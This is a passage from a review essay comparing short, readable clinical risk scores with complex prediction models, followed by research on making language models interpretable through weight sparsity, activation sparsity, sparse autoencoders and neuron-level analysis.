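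A laboratory can measure fragment length and a doctor can understand it, which isn't true of the internal features of Pleiades. Requiring each measure to hold up under repeated resampling also addresses the instability that affected the breast cancer lists, though the sample of 81 people is about as small as the one behind the 70-gene signature. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect something other than the disease, such as how the samples were collected. The final test did not detect Parkinson's disease (its AUC was 0.51), which suggests that it isn't picking up brain disease in general.

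## Whether short risk scores match large clinical models

Doctors have used short risk scores for decades, so many studies directly compare scores that staff can work out by hand with models that need a computer. The results depend mainly on the kind of data. Complex models usually add little accuracy when they work from a table of measurements that someone has already chosen, but they tend to add more when they work from whole health records, brain recordings or images.

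### Tables of chosen measurements

*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covers 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that compared logistic regression with methods such as random forests and neural networks. Ridge and lasso models counted as logistic regression. The median study had 1,250 patients and 19 candidate predictors.

These studies contained 282 comparisons of AUCs. The reviewers checked each one for five signs of an unfair comparison, such as giving the two methods different predictors or tuning a model on the data later used to test it. Where at least one sign was present or the report was unclear, machine learning did clearly better, by enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. In the 145 comparisons with none of these problems, the average difference was zero.

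That zero difference has a wide margin of error. If regression had an AUC of 0.75, the 95% confidence interval for machine learning's average AUC would run from 0.71 to 0.78. The review is therefore evidence against a large general advantage for machine learning, but not against a gain of 0.02 or 0.03. On the other hand, most of the regressions could probably have been better, since only seven of the 71 studies checked whether a predictor had a curved effect.

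A more recent review, *Comparing logistic regression and machine learning for obesity risk prediction*, found average AUCs of 0.75 for regression and 0.76 for machine learning, a difference that could easily be chance. Three quarters of the studies it covered had a high risk of bias. In *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men*, logistic regression and three kinds of tree ensemble were almost equally accurate. The researchers attribute this to risk rising fairly steadily with age and body mass index, which leaves little else for flexible models to detect. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that researchers would gain more from improving their data than from debating which model to use.

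These studies compare types of model rather than models of different lengths. A regression may use every column in the table, and Christodoulou and colleagues excluded images, signals and other data with very many variables. To measure how much accuracy a short list loses, researchers have to limit the number of items and test the shorter model against a longer one.

### A seizure score with six items

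Some critically ill patients have seizures that cause no visible movement. Doctors can detect them only with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and continuous recording is expensive. In *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients* (2017), Struck, Ustun and colleagues built a score called 2HELPS2B to estimate the risk. They built it from 5,427 recordings from three American hospitals, using an algorithm that searches for the best whole-number points, with a limit of six items.

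| Finding | Points |
|---|---:|
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 |
| Repeating discharges or slow waves on one side of the brain, or independent repeating discharges on both | 1 |
| Isolated discharges of the kind seen in epilepsy | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |
| Any earlier seizure | 1 |

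A total of 0 means a 5% risk of seizure, 1 means 12%, 2 means 27%, 3 means 50%, 4 means 73%, 5 means 88%, and 6 or 7 means more than 95%. For example, a patient with an earlier seizure and isolated discharges scores 2, which means a 27% risk.

In cross-validation, the short score had an AUC of 0.819. A penalised regression with no limit on its length and no rounding used 21 of 29 variables and had an AUC of 0.837, about 0.018 higher. The short score's calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match the share of patients who have the outcome, was only slightly worse. Its average calibration error was 2.7%, compared with 2.0% for the regression.

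The researchers also tried a penalised regression with the same limits as the short score. Its AUC was 0.821, slightly better than 2HELPS2B's, but it was less well calibrated, with an error of 8.9%. Comparing only the AUCs would not have shown this difference, which matters a great deal to a doctor who wants to know whether the risk is 5% or 14%.

The longer model was also a weighted sum, so comparing the score with a more flexible model might have shown a bigger gap in accuracy. All the models also depended on trained readers to reduce hours of brain-wave recordings to a few standard findings. The score is short partly because these readers do the hardest part of the work.

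### An intensive-care score with 15 measurements

Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, built point scores that use data from a patient's first day in intensive care to predict death in hospital. Their algorithm limits the number of measurements in a score and can also ensure that a worse value, such as a worse bilirubin level, never lowers the score. They trained it on 30,238 patients in MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital.

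The 15-item version uses age, temperature, heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, level of consciousness, urine output and five blood measurements. The other three items are whether the patient is on mechanical ventilation, has metastatic cancer, and came in for planned surgery.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Age | 0 up to 45, 4 up to 60, 7 up to 74, 11 up to 80, then 13 |
| Lowest breathing rate per minute | 0 up to 9.5, 2 up to 13, 5 up to 17, then 9 |
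| Highest blood urea nitrogen, a sign of kidney trouble | 0 up to 15, 2 up to 23, 5 up to 64, then 7 |
| Mechanical ventilation | 9 |
| Metastatic cancer | 10 |

A 78-year-old on a ventilator whose breathing rate never fell below 15 gets 11 + 9 + 5 = 25 points from those items. If the other 12 items added no points, the risk of death would be 1.1%. A total of 50 points means a 12.7% risk, and 67 points means a 50% risk.

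Zhu and colleagues then tested their scores on eICU, a much larger database from other American hospitals.

| Score | Measurements | AUC in eICU |
|---|---:|---:|
| OASIS | 10 | 0.805 |
| New score | 10 | 0.844 |
| SAPS II | 17 | 0.844 |
| New score | 15 | 0.859 |
| New score | 40 | 0.864 |
| APACHE IVa | 142 | 0.873 |

OASIS, SAPS II and APACHE are established intensive-care scores. The new score's AUC was 0.039 higher than that of OASIS when both used ten measurements, which shows how much a careful search can improve a short model. APACHE uses 142 measurements, but its AUC was only 0.014 higher than that of the new score with 15.

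APACHE was worse than the new 15-item score at estimating the level of risk. Among men in eICU, deaths were only 73% of the number predicted by APACHE IV, a closely related version, and 105% of the number predicted by the 15-item score. APACHE is older and nobody refitted it for this test, so updating it would probably correct much of the error. Refitting might also improve its AUC, so the 0.014 difference may understate how much the additional measurements help.

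Zhu and colleagues also compared their scores with machine learning models within MIMIC-III. Random forests had the highest AUC but used about a million parameters, while the point scores used at most 82. They describe the accuracy as comparable. Rudin, a leading advocate of readable models, co-authored both this study and the 2017 seizure study. An independent group might have put more effort into the complex models.

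### Whole health records and brain recordings

A hospital record contains thousands of entries that no bedside score uses, including drug orders, old diagnoses and doctors' notes. In 2018 Alvin Rajkomar and colleagues at Google trained deep networks on the full records of 216,221 hospital stays at two American medical centres. The study became well known because the networks outperformed conventional scores, but its supplement also reported a penalised logistic regression that used the full record. These are the AUCs at the first hospital.

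| Outcome | Conventional score | Regression on the full record | Deep networks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Death in hospital | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Most of the improvement over the short scores came with the regression, which was far too long to read. The short scores therefore did lose accuracy here, but only a small part of the loss came from avoiding deep learning. They were also adapted from published scores, and a short score with items chosen from the full record might have closed some of the gap.

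Since then, researchers have built foundation models for health records, which learn to predict the next event in a patient's history, much as a language model predicts the next word. They can then be used to make many different predictions. In 2025 the medical records company Epic and its academic partners described a family of such models, trained on 115 billion events from 118 million patients. Across 78 tasks, they generally matched or outperformed models that the researchers had trained for each task separately. This makes them very convenient for a hospital that wants dozens of predictions. But the task-specific models were not the best possible short scores, so the result does not measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring a readable model.

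Another model from 2025, Delphi-2M, predicts the onset of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's medical history. Moritz Gerstung and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 people in UK Biobank. It generally matched or beat established risk models for single diseases. Diabetes was an exception, because a single blood test, HbA1c, predicted it more accurately. HbA1c directly measures average blood sugar over the past few months, and doctors use it to diagnose diabetes, so a history of diagnoses is a poor substitute for it.

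The benefit of raw data is easier to isolate in *Development of a deep learning-based prediction model for postoperative delirium*, which compares models for predicting delirium, a state of confusion that can follow surgery. A logistic regression using age, sex and three summaries of the EEG during the operation had an AUC of 0.729. Random forests and boosted trees using the same five inputs reached 0.764 to 0.801. A deep network that analysed the raw EEG reached 0.870.

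A more flexible model therefore added up to 0.07, and the full recording added about as much again. This split between the two gains is approximate because the confidence intervals are wide (0.62 to 0.83 for the regression and 0.79 to 0.94 for the network). Still, the five inputs probably left out much of the information in the EEG. Better summaries might let a short model recover some of it, as trained readers do for the seizure score.

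### Left and right in mammograms

Mirai is a neural network, trained on images from 56,786 patients, that estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a mammogram. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, suspected that it relied on differences between the two breasts. When they removed every difference by replacing the image of one breast with a mirror image of the other, Mirai consistently predicted a low risk, even for women with a visible abnormality that needed investigation.

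They built a simpler model, AsymMirai, around this finding:

1. The same type of image network that Mirai uses turns each of the four standard images into numerical features at many locations.
2. For each of the two viewing angles, AsymMirai compares the left and right breasts location by location and takes the largest difference.
3. The average of those two differences is the risk score.

AsymMirai can draw a box around the tissue that produced the score. Its features still come from a deep network, so a radiologist can see where the model found a difference but not exactly how it measured it.

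Donnelly and colleagues compared the two models on patients from Emory University. Fewer women had enough follow-up for the longer periods.

| Period | Patients | AsymMirai, AUC | Mirai, AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 year | 16,314 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 3 years | 8,408 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 5 years | 5,419 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

All three differences are statistically significant. The comparison may even favor AsymMirai, because the researchers trained it on other Emory patients, while Mirai's developers used images from elsewhere. The correlation between the two models' scores was about 0.7, so asymmetry accounts for roughly half of the variation in Mirai's scores. Mirai evidently also uses other information, some of which is useful for prediction.

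The box helped to explain mistakes. In three women who did not develop cancer, AsymMirai had reacted to a breast implant missing from one image, a badly positioned breast and harmless calcium deposits, respectively. A radiologist could see this and disregard the score. Mirai correctly gave the first woman a low risk but ranked the other two in the 84th and 95th percentiles and gave no explanation.

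AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.92 in 183 women for whom it highlighted nearly the same tissue at successive screenings. Such consistency might help doctors decide when to trust the score. But the group is small, and the researchers tried several definitions of "nearly the same" on these data, so the figure needs confirmation in other patients.

### Transfer to other hospitals

A model can lose accuracy in a new hospital because the patients, equipment or record-keeping differ. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) that deep networks are especially vulnerable because their many inputs give them more chances to rely on misleading clues. He cites models that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays partly from text printed on the image and the position of the patient's shoulders. Clues that work well in one collection of images can fail in another.

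The six-item seizure score was nearly as accurate on new patients. Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, applied it to 2,111 new patients at six centres in the United States and Belgium. Its AUC was 0.804, compared with 0.819 in the original study, and its calibration error rose from 2.7% to 4.0%. Neither change was statistically significant. One of the six centres had also supplied patients for the original study. The researchers did not test the 21-variable regression, so we don't know whether it would have kept its small advantage over the score.

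Mirai's results vary much more. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports that Mirai's concordance index, a version of the AUC for outcomes that take time to appear, was between 0.76 and 0.81 in the United States, Sweden and Taiwan. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports an overall index of 0.63 in Mexican women. The index was also 0.63 on one manufacturer's machines but 0.55 on another's, although the second estimate is very imprecise.

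The choice of test images can affect measured accuracy as much as the choice of model. An earlier test of Mirai at Emory included mammograms that doctors had ordered to investigate a suspected problem. When Donnelly and colleagues kept only routine screening mammograms, Mirai's five-year AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.71, a drop as large as the gap between Mirai and AsymMirai.

However, complex models don't always transfer badly. *Outcome Prediction of Postanoxic Coma* compared three models that use the EEG to predict recovery after cardiac arrest: a logistic regression with two features, a random forest with nine, and a deep network. The researchers trained them on 663 recordings from two Dutch hospitals and tested them on 208 from three others. The deep network performed best overall. Readable scores can also fail, as the encephalitis seizure score did when researchers tested it internationally.

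Medical knowledge may help more than brevity alone. Zhu and colleagues found that their scores were more accurate in the new hospitals when they allowed some risks to change only in the medically plausible direction. This constraint prevents the model from learning an odd pattern that occurred by chance in the Boston data. Developers can build the same constraint into some complex models, including boosted trees.

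### The asthma rule

A model can be accurate on all the data researchers test it on and still harm patients if hospitals used it. In the mid-1990s, an American research project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat those at low risk at home. A neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another method in the project, which generated readable rules, produced the rule that asthma lowered the risk of death.

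Pneumonia patients with asthma did die at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment there lowered their death rate. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could be sure what else it had learned, so the researchers decided not to use it on patients.

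In 2015, Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, worked with colleagues to fit an additive model with a limited number of pair terms to data on 14,199 pneumonia patients. The asthma effect appeared as a single term, which an expert could remove or redraw. This time the readable model was also the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression.

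Test data could not have exposed the problem. Suppose 20% of patients with asthma would die at home but only 5% die with intensive care, while 10% of other patients die with usual care. A model that gives patients with asthma a 5% risk matches past outcomes and will score well on any test set from hospitals that also give them intensive care. If a hospital uses the prediction to send them home, 20% will die. Correcting the rule would probably lower the measured AUC, even though it would make the model safer.

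The AUC measured how well the models predicted death under the care that patients received. The hospital needed to know what would happen with less care, which is a causal question. Making the model readable did not settle that question, but it allowed a doctor to notice that the predictions reflected the care patients had received. Researchers could also address the problem directly, by recording treatments and estimating their effects or by running a trial.

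The asthma rule was fairly easy to spot because it contradicted something every doctor knows. A short, readable model gives experts a chance to find dangerous rules, but they may still miss less familiar errors. Grote cites research in which people struggled to find faults in quite simple models because they had too much information to take in.

### When 0.01 or 0.05 of AUC changes a decision

Even when the AUC measures the right thing, it does not measure how many patients a better model would help. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, 500 of whom will deteriorate, and enough staff to watch the 1,000 with the highest scores. The table assumes that the scores of patients who will deteriorate and those who won't follow normal distributions with the same spread.

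| AUC | Patients watched | Deteriorating patients among them | False alarms |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.80 | 1,000 | 211 | 789 |
| 0.81 | 1,000 | 220 | 780 |
| 0.85 | 1,000 | 259 | 741 |

Raising the AUC by 0.01 finds nine more of the 500 patients, and raising it by 0.05 finds 48 more. The smaller gain might not justify a model that staff can't check, particularly if the difference could be due to chance or would disappear at another hospital. If the larger gain is reliable and early treatment saves lives, giving it up would be hard to defend.

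Decision curve analysis puts benefits and false alarms on one scale. If doctors would accept nine false alarms to find one deteriorating patient, each false alarm subtracts one ninth of a detected case. The three models then have net benefits of about 123, 133 and 177 cases. Only one of the 71 studies that Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed included such an analysis.

Under the same assumptions, if 3% of women will develop cancer within five years and the 10% with the highest scores get an extra scan, a model with an AUC of 0.71 would flag about 30 of every 100 future cancers, while AsymMirai, with 0.66, would flag about 24. A screening programme would have to decide whether being able to see and dismiss obvious errors makes up for flagging six fewer cancers.

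A more accurate model sometimes doesn't change what doctors do, because they choose between only a few actions. In the 2020 study, Struck and colleagues used the seizure score after the first hour of EEG to decide how long to keep recording. Patients with no points and no seizure in that hour had about a 3% risk of one within 72 hours, so they needed no further recording. The researchers recommended 12 hours for patients with one point and at least 24 for those with two or more. A longer model would improve these decisions only if it assigned more patients to the right group.

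When a decision depends on a fixed level of risk, as this one does, calibration can matter more than ranking. Doubling every predicted risk leaves the AUC unchanged, as long as none exceeds 100%, but a patient with a true risk of 3% would appear to have a 6% risk and stay on the monitor. Christodoulou and colleagues found that 79% of the studies they reviewed did not discuss calibration.

### Grote's case for readable clinical models

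The philosopher Thomas Grote argues that readable models are the most promising response to opacity in medicine, though he defends them only under certain conditions. He thinks opacity is a problem when it keeps people from doing something they need to do. The two needs he considers most important are knowing whether a model will work in other settings and helping doctors decide when to overrule it.

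Grote's main opponents think reliability is enough. Alex John London points out that doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, provided trials have shown that they work, and asks why a prediction model should face a stricter test. Grote replies that drug trial results usually carry over to new settings better than the results of model tests do. He cites an eye-disease model that outperformed specialists during development but couldn't grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. He also objects that a doctor who can only defer to a model can't discuss its reasoning with the patient.

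This reply supports testing models locally more than it supports requiring short ones. A hospital can test a black box on its own patients before relying on it, and a readable model needs the same test. The argument about overruling a model is stronger, because local tests show how often a model fails but not whether it is failing for a particular patient.

Grote distinguishes strong readability, as in a small decision tree or regression, from moderate readability, where part of a deep network can be inspected. He doubts that strongly readable models can compete where deep networks perform exceptionally well, so for images he favours the moderate kind, which includes designs like AsymMirai. His example is a mammography model that compares a suspicious area with typical cases. Its AUC was about 0.07 lower than that of radiologists, and Grote considers it unclear how the model compares with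 unrestricted deep networks. Donnelly and colleagues, four of whom had also developed that model, found that AsymMirai's AUC was up to 0.05 lower than Mirai's on a related task.

Grote says researchers still need to show that these designs give developers better control, reduce doctors' errors, and work where medical knowledge is incomplete. He also accepts that new architectures could refute the claim that readable models are about as accurate as less readable ones. If readable models are less accurate, he thinks the choice may come down to values, and he would prefer a stable, well-understood model to one that performs very well in some conditions and fails badly in others.

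Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, later argued that value judgements are less important than this suggests. They claim that once people specify where and why they will use a model, they can either find one that is both accurate and readable or see that one option is the better source of knowledge. The pneumonia case fits that claim well. If the purpose is to decide who can safely stay at home, the asthma rule is wrong for the task, and a higher AUC doesn't count in favour of a model that uses it.

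It is harder to apply to Mirai and AsymMirai. Their purpose is clear, but Mirai is more accurate and less readable. Choosing between them means weighing missed cancers against errors that a radiologist could have caught, and nobody has measured how many of those errors radiologists would catch.

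## What it costs to make a language model sparse inside

AsymMirai shows where two breasts differ, but a deep network still produces the features it compares. Other researchers want to make the inside of deep networks readable too, and much of their work is on language models.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. It represents each token as a list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. In a typical layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a set of neurons processes the result. Each neuron computes a number, called its activation, from the list and adds a fixed pattern to the list in proportion to that activation.

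The usual measure of performance is the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a long text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and 0.25 gives 1.39, so a lower loss is better.

A model can be sparse because most of its weights are zero, or because few of its neurons are active at any moment. Researchers can train a new model to be sparse, or they can translate the activity of an existing model into sparse features. Sparsity doesn't guarantee that people can understand the result, so researchers have to check that in both cases.

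### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each layer's matrices and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has so few connections that the model can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

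The researchers measured readability by the size of the model's circuits, the parts of the model that perform particular tasks. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of neurons and other components that could do it with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. It froze the other components at their average activations, so they carried no information about the example. The researchers then counted the nonzero weights between the remaining components.

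When a sparse and a dense model had the same training loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention step uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

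The researchers used another circuit to predict a mistake. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the text so far. Extra text should dilute that signal, and the full model did close long nested lists incorrectly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so the researchers had found a weakness in ordinary models by studying a readable one. But they interpreted only three circuits by hand, chose ones that looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

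For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but raises the loss. Larger models improve this tradeoff. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights had both a lower loss and smaller circuits. However, Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Better methods could close some of that gap, but the hardware is also better suited to dense models. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, and about 60 trillion on everything else. Sparse models can't make good use of the faster circuits because their nonzero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues expect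 that models of this kind will never be as efficient as dense ones and are unlikely to reach frontier ability.

A developer with a fixed amount of compute would therefore get a sparse model about as capable as a dense one trained with 100 to 1,000 times less compute. The study's lead author doesn't propose training everyday models this way. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he calls having to train a new model a downside that his team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

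The team also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense model, with a translator between the two at every step. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to use the other kind of mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

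### Checking the circuits and the single weights

A small circuit can do a task differently from the full model. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the OpenAI experiment with three tasks in simple English. Sparse models clearly had smaller circuits on two tasks, but the result on the third was mixed.

Drori then gave the search algorithm a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to continue a phrase about a man with "is" and a phrase about a woman with "when". The algorithm found about 30 components that did this with more than 95% accuracy, although there was no reason for the model to have learned such a rule. The real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about ten components.

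In another task, the model read about two people and had to choose "him" or "her" for the first one. The examples used for the search always had two people of opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by picking the pronoun that didn't fit the second name. The full model can't have relied on that shortcut, because it was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. Yet many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that almost always failed on same-gender sentences.

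These circuits are short and look readable, but they are not faithful. Drori blames the search algorithm and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising. Gao and colleagues had checked that deleting a circuit ruins the model's performance on the task, which shows that the components matter but not that they work the way the circuit suggests.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid this problem by testing one weight at a time on ordinary text:

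1. They set the weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most.
2. A language model reads those passages and proposes up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the token is *import* or *from*".
3. They restore the weight only where the rule holds, which should undo at least 75% of the damage. Then they restore it only where the rule doesn't hold, which should undo at most 25%.
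4. They repeat the test with the best rule on text that the language model has not seen.

A rule that applies to more than half of all tokens doesn't count. The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | One new text | Reliably, over ten new texts |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
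| Pythia-70m, a standard dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's comparison is the cleanest because its two models have the same architecture and training text. Most of the dense models' apparent successes failed the stricter test, which suggests that those successes were largely due to chance.

Even in the best sparse model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable description. Among the weights with the largest effects, about a quarter have one. Some weights may lack one because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens and so couldn't express anything abstract. Knowing when a weight matters also doesn't tell us what it does. All four models are tiny by current standards. Pythia-70m has 70 million weights, and the sparse models have only tens of thousands of nonzero weights.

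### Trading width for sparsity

It is much cheaper to limit the number of active neurons than the number of weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, let only the K neurons with the largest activations in each layer have any effect on a token. They trained 35 five-layer models on simple children's stories, varying K and the number of neurons, and fitted this formula to the results:

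loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

M is the width, the number of neurons per layer divided by 256. The formula accounts for 94% of the variation in loss between the models.

Reducing K from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, a rise of about 3%. Offsetting that rise takes about 2.3 times as many neurons (8^(0.015/0.038)). The ends of the exponents' 95% confidence intervals give multiples from about 1.9 to 3.

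The main sparse model has 8,192 neurons per layer, of which eight are active at a time. Its loss is about the same as that of a dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer, so making the model this sparse took eight times as many neurons.

To test readability, Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe a neuron from the passages that activated it most, then use the description to predict which of 20 other passages would activate it. GPT-4o-mini was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for the dense model with the same loss (guessing would score 50%). A dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer scored 66.7%, so the extra width accounts for little of the improvement.

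The circuits were also small. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of the probability the full model gave it. On 15 other prompts the median was 12 neurons, and one prompt needed more than 50.

The extra neurons add computation, because the model has to calculate all 8,192 activations to find the largest eight. In the widest model with K set to 8, about 23% of neurons almost never fired. The formula describes models that only write children's stories, so applying it to a frontier model would be guesswork.

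According to *Anthropic's SoLU softmax linear unit*, an earlier attempt using a new activation function raised the share of neurons that a person could quickly make sense of from 35% to 60% without hurting performance. But it may have done so partly by making other features harder to find.

### Rewriting the activity of a finished model

All these methods require training a new model. A sparse autoencoder instead works on an existing one. It is a small network that takes the list of numbers x at one point in the model, converts it into a much longer list of feature strengths h, and then rebuilds the original as x̂:

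h = ReLU(Ax + a)

x̂ = Bh + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training chooses the tables A and B and the constants a and b to minimise

Σ (x − x̂)² + λ Σ h

The second term is the lasso's penalty, which pushes most of the feature strengths to zero. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 autoencoders, including newer variants of this design, on models with two to nine billion weights. Each autoencoder had about 16,000 features, of which roughly 50 to 820 were active per token.

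Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary has three features, with the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild x exactly with strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two, or with a strength of 5 on the third alone. Using the third alone gives a lower penalty, so the autoencoder does that. But with λ = 1, the best strength is 4.5 instead of 5, because lowering the strength reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. The rebuilt list is (2.7, 3.6), close but not equal to x.

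Researchers measure the effect of such errors by replacing x with x̂ and letting the rest of the model run. In 2024, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's internal activity. When OpenAI replaced the activity at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute, which is a large loss for a change to a single layer. The original model is unchanged, so the loss matters only to someone who wants to rely on the features as a complete account of its activity.

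Newer methods replace more of the model. Anthropic (2025) identifies features and then traces how they interact. It uses transcoders, which predict a set of neurons' output from their input instead of copying the output. When features replaced all the neurons in an 18-layer research model, the substitute chose the same next token as the original about half the time. To trace how the original model reached a particular answer, researchers usually add the substitute's error back as an extra term, which they can't interpret.

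Some of the error comes from features the dictionary is too small to include, but some is harder to explain. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that autoencoder errors changed a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. Later that year, Joshua Engels and colleagues could predict about half of the error from the original activity with a linear formula. The other half seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features. Larger autoencoders also did poorly on mostly the same passages as smaller ones. A bigger dictionary may therefore recover only part of what is missing.

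Low error doesn't guarantee the right features either. Nobody knows the right features of an ordinary model, but in the sparse model that Korznikov and colleagues trained, they are the neurons. An autoencoder with the correct number of features rebuilt the activity with a relative squared error of 3.8%, but the average similarity between a real neuron's pattern and the closest feature was 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder did better, with an error of 1% and a similarity of 0.71.

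Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Readable features are also not always useful. Wang and colleagues tested how well they could steer a model's writing by strengthening a feature, and found that autoencoders with more readable features were only slightly better for this, with a rank correlation of 0.30.

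### The case for ordinary neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses each neuron for several concepts. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the evidence and could study the neurons directly.

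In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of a model's neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, have one main role, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related roles, and he doesn't yet understand 2–4%. He thinks many apparent mixtures of roles arise when a neuron's original role broadens. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

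Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an image network whose last layer had almost no readable neurons. He first changed its architecture, using techniques other engineers had developed to help deep networks learn. In the retrained network, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, although the model was no larger and had the same training data. If language models are similar, making their neurons readable might not reduce accuracy at all. But Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job for a neuron and on how many weak activations he includes.

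His colleagues tested the idea more formally in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of expert activations for each token, the loss rose by 2.9%. Loss falls very slowly as developers add compute, so under a scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a 2.9% rise is like training with a little over half the compute. This gap is still much smaller than the tenfold gap for GPT-4, though the two tests are not directly comparable.

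Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When it used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, the simulation undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reported similar findings from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, and adds "John" to the output in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two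 unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Using these neurons can still reduce accuracy. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

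Superposition seems to occur in some conditions. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse layers, which had 8,192. A typical dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse ones, and the example they examined mixed body parts with expressions of time. Cammarata expects a smaller network to learn broader concepts instead, such as one neuron for all cars. A layer trained to copy a larger one may behave differently from a network that learns on its own, so this experiment doesn't settle the dispute.

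### How the number of active neurons grows

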